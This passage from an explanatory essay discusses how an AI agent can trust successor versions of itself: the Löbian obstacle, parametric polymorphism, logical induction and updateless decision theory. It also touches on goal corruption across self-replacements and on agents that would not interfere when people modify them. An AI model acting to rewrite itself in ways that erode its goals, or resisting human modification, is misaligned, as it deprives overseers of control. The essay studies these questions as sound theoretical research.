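It is also dangerous for a program to trust its successor too much. Fallenstein and Soares describe a *procrastination paradox*, in which incorrect reasoning lets an agent put off an important task for ever. Suppose the dispenser's scales must be recalibrated eventually, but it doesn't matter when. Program A can do the job today or leave it to tomorrow's version, which will take an action only if it can prove that the job will eventually get done. If A accepts whatever tomorrow's version would prove, it can conclude that leaving the job is fine. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the day after, and the scales are never recalibrated. The person who skips her Italian practice can see that she is learning nothing, but each version of the program has what looks like a proof that the job will get done.

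Fallenstein proposed a partial solution called *parametric polymorphism*. In a simplified version, T contains a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified whole number. T has axioms stating that if T proves a sentence about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then the sentence is true of κ − 1. These axioms replace an outright statement that T is sound. They are trivially true when κ is 0, so if the rest of T is true, everything T proves is true in that case. The new axioms are then true when κ is 1, so everything T proves is true in that case too, and the same argument can be repeated for each following whole number.

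A now approves an act if T proves that the act will lead to no dangerous dose for the next κ days. B will apply the same test tomorrow. If κ is 0, A has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the axioms let A infer from B's proofs that there will be no dangerous dose for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. Together with a safe day today, that makes κ days, so A can approve B. Because B uses the same theory, it can approve its own successor in the same way.

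The method also prevents procrastination if the program must prove that someone will recalibrate the scales within κ days. Since κ might be 0, A can't prove that tomorrow is soon enough, so it has to do the job today. But the method gives A a weaker assurance than it gives an outsider, who can see that the argument about κ works for every whole number, and hence that no dangerous dose will ever occur. A can't use that argument in T, because it would amount to proving T's soundness.

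Whether an agent can approve its successor also depends on the environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) explains that the agents in his work with Fallenstein can approve similar successors if they can prove certain basic properties of their environment. He shows that some causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what, meet this condition. An agent might not be able to prove these properties of a hospital, where a nurse could put the wrong drug in a drawer.

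### Agents that do not act on proofs

An obvious objection is that real agents don't require proof before they act. Clara never proved that she should see the dentist, and people rely on their later judgement without first proving that they reason soundly. An artificial agent would presumably also have to act on probable beliefs about the world.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* also argues that an agent that acts on conclusions reached in a logic must already believe that the logic is sound. The agent holds this belief outside the logic and can't prove it within the logic. If the belief also covers proofs that other agents find, the agent can trust its successor's proofs and the obstacle disappears.

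This describes human confidence in arithmetic fairly well, but it doesn't remove the difficulty for A. If A acts on this outside belief, its decisions rest on both the logic and the belief. A successor that reasons as freely as A will also rely on both, so A has to trust the combination to approve it. If A trusts only the logic, it can approve only successors that rely on less than it does, so the theories again weaken with each successor.

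MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defends the model in its report as the best available formal account of *abstract* reasoning about a successor. The usual alternative, expected utility maximisation, doesn't respect the Vingean principle, because an ideal maximiser has already worked out the consequences of everything it might do. MIRI also argues that whatever obstructs proofs will probably obstruct reliable practical reasoning too, according to a rough summary in a review published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

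That further reason is a conjecture, and human beings are some evidence against it. But a program might replace itself far more often than people change their own minds and habits. If each replacement had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the program's goal, the goal would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million replacements. An agent that expected to make so many changes would need much better grounds for trusting each one than people usually have for trusting themselves, though this doesn't show that those grounds must be proofs.

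Designers can also avoid part of the problem by never replacing the component that checks proofs. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, considers a "suggester-verifier" design, in which one part of the agent proposes an act together with a proof, and a simpler part checks the proof before the agent acts. The agent can freely improve the suggester, since a bad suggestion will fail the check. The Löbian obstacle returns only when the agent tries to replace the verifier.

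### Trust in degrees

An agent that reasons with probabilities can trust its later self without assuming that everything the later self concludes is true. Philosophers had already considered a principle of this kind, Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection*, which Briggs discusses in *Distorted Reflection*. It requires a person's present confidence in a claim to equal the confidence she expects to have in it later. If Clara is sure that tomorrow she will be 80 per cent confident that the surgery is open, she should be 80 per cent confident today.

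Reflection has many apparent counterexamples. The pianist might expect that after a second glass of wine she will be quite sure she plays better drunk, but this shouldn't convince her now. The principle is plausible only when the later self has learned more or thought longer and nothing has impaired her judgement.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that meets this condition by design. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to prove or refute them, and revises them as it computes more. The traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who has done more mathematics could exploit even a sensible person this way. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no betting strategy a computer can run reasonably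 fast makes unlimited profits from the reasoner's probabilities while risking only a limited loss.

One of the results is a form of self-trust. Let ℙₙ be the reasoner's probabilities on day *n* and ℙₘ its probabilities on some later day *m*. Then, roughly,

ℙₙ(φ | ℙₘ(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*.

If a logical inductor assumes that it will later consider φ more than *p* likely, it already considers φ at least about *p* likely. The symbol ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows". Hinchman's planner trusts her earlier self only while nothing suggests that she shouldn't. The logical inductor can trust its later self because someone could profit from any predictable fault in its later beliefs.

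This avoids the all-or-nothing demand that A could not meet, but it provides less than A needs. The result holds only in the long run, so it guarantees nothing about beliefs on any particular day. It covers the later beliefs of the same reasoner, not those of a differently built successor. It also covers only beliefs, so showing that a later self will *act* for the goal requires a theory of choice as well.

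### Tiling without proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier selves trust its later selves to keep them. The paper applies the same idea to people and programs. A program that trusted people in this sense would not prefer to interfere when they modified it.

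They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. He had not shown that probabilistic agents tile, so they sketch proofs for agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, much like an agent that follows Meacham's cohesive decision theory. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, it can only lose by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so the updateless agent pays.

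In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is *fair*, meaning that results depend on how the agent behaves and not on how it thinks or whether it has rewritten itself. For any policy that involves rewriting, another policy then produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Kavka's toxin puzzle can be fair in this sense if the billionaire uses his scanner to pay exactly those programs that would drink the toxin. An updateless program would win the money by drinking, without installing the locked policy that a realistic agent would need.

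Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every act in advance, so no earlier self has to trust a later one whose acts it can't predict. They turn instead to a version in which the agent chooses each response separately.

This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it probably chooses red on the other occasion, it will choose red now, and it would gain by rewriting itself to choose its whole policy at once. To show that the agent has no incentive to rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it doesn't face problems like this. They also assume that each rewrite changes only one response and can't force further rewrites.

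Under these and a few other assumptions, the agent needn't know what it will do later, only that it will choose by the same rule. This satisfies the Vingean principle, or nearly does. The agent must also be able to estimate how good its later choice will be, without underestimating it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. Clara was confident that she would choose a reasonable way across town, but she could not have said exactly how good that choice would be.

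They hope to replace this assumption with something like logical induction, but the two theories aren't yet compatible. An updateless agent defers to its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. Clara would be in a similar position if she had to keep the commitments she would have made as a small child. The agent should learn from further thought without giving up the commitments that made rewriting unnecessary.

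Demski and colleagues illustrate the balance they want with another coin game. This time the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely at the start, and the agent watches some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and refuse to pay if the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to be similarly selective about using the results of its own thinking. They conjecture that extra conditions on a logical inductor's beliefs would achieve this and lead to a more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic", tiling theorem.
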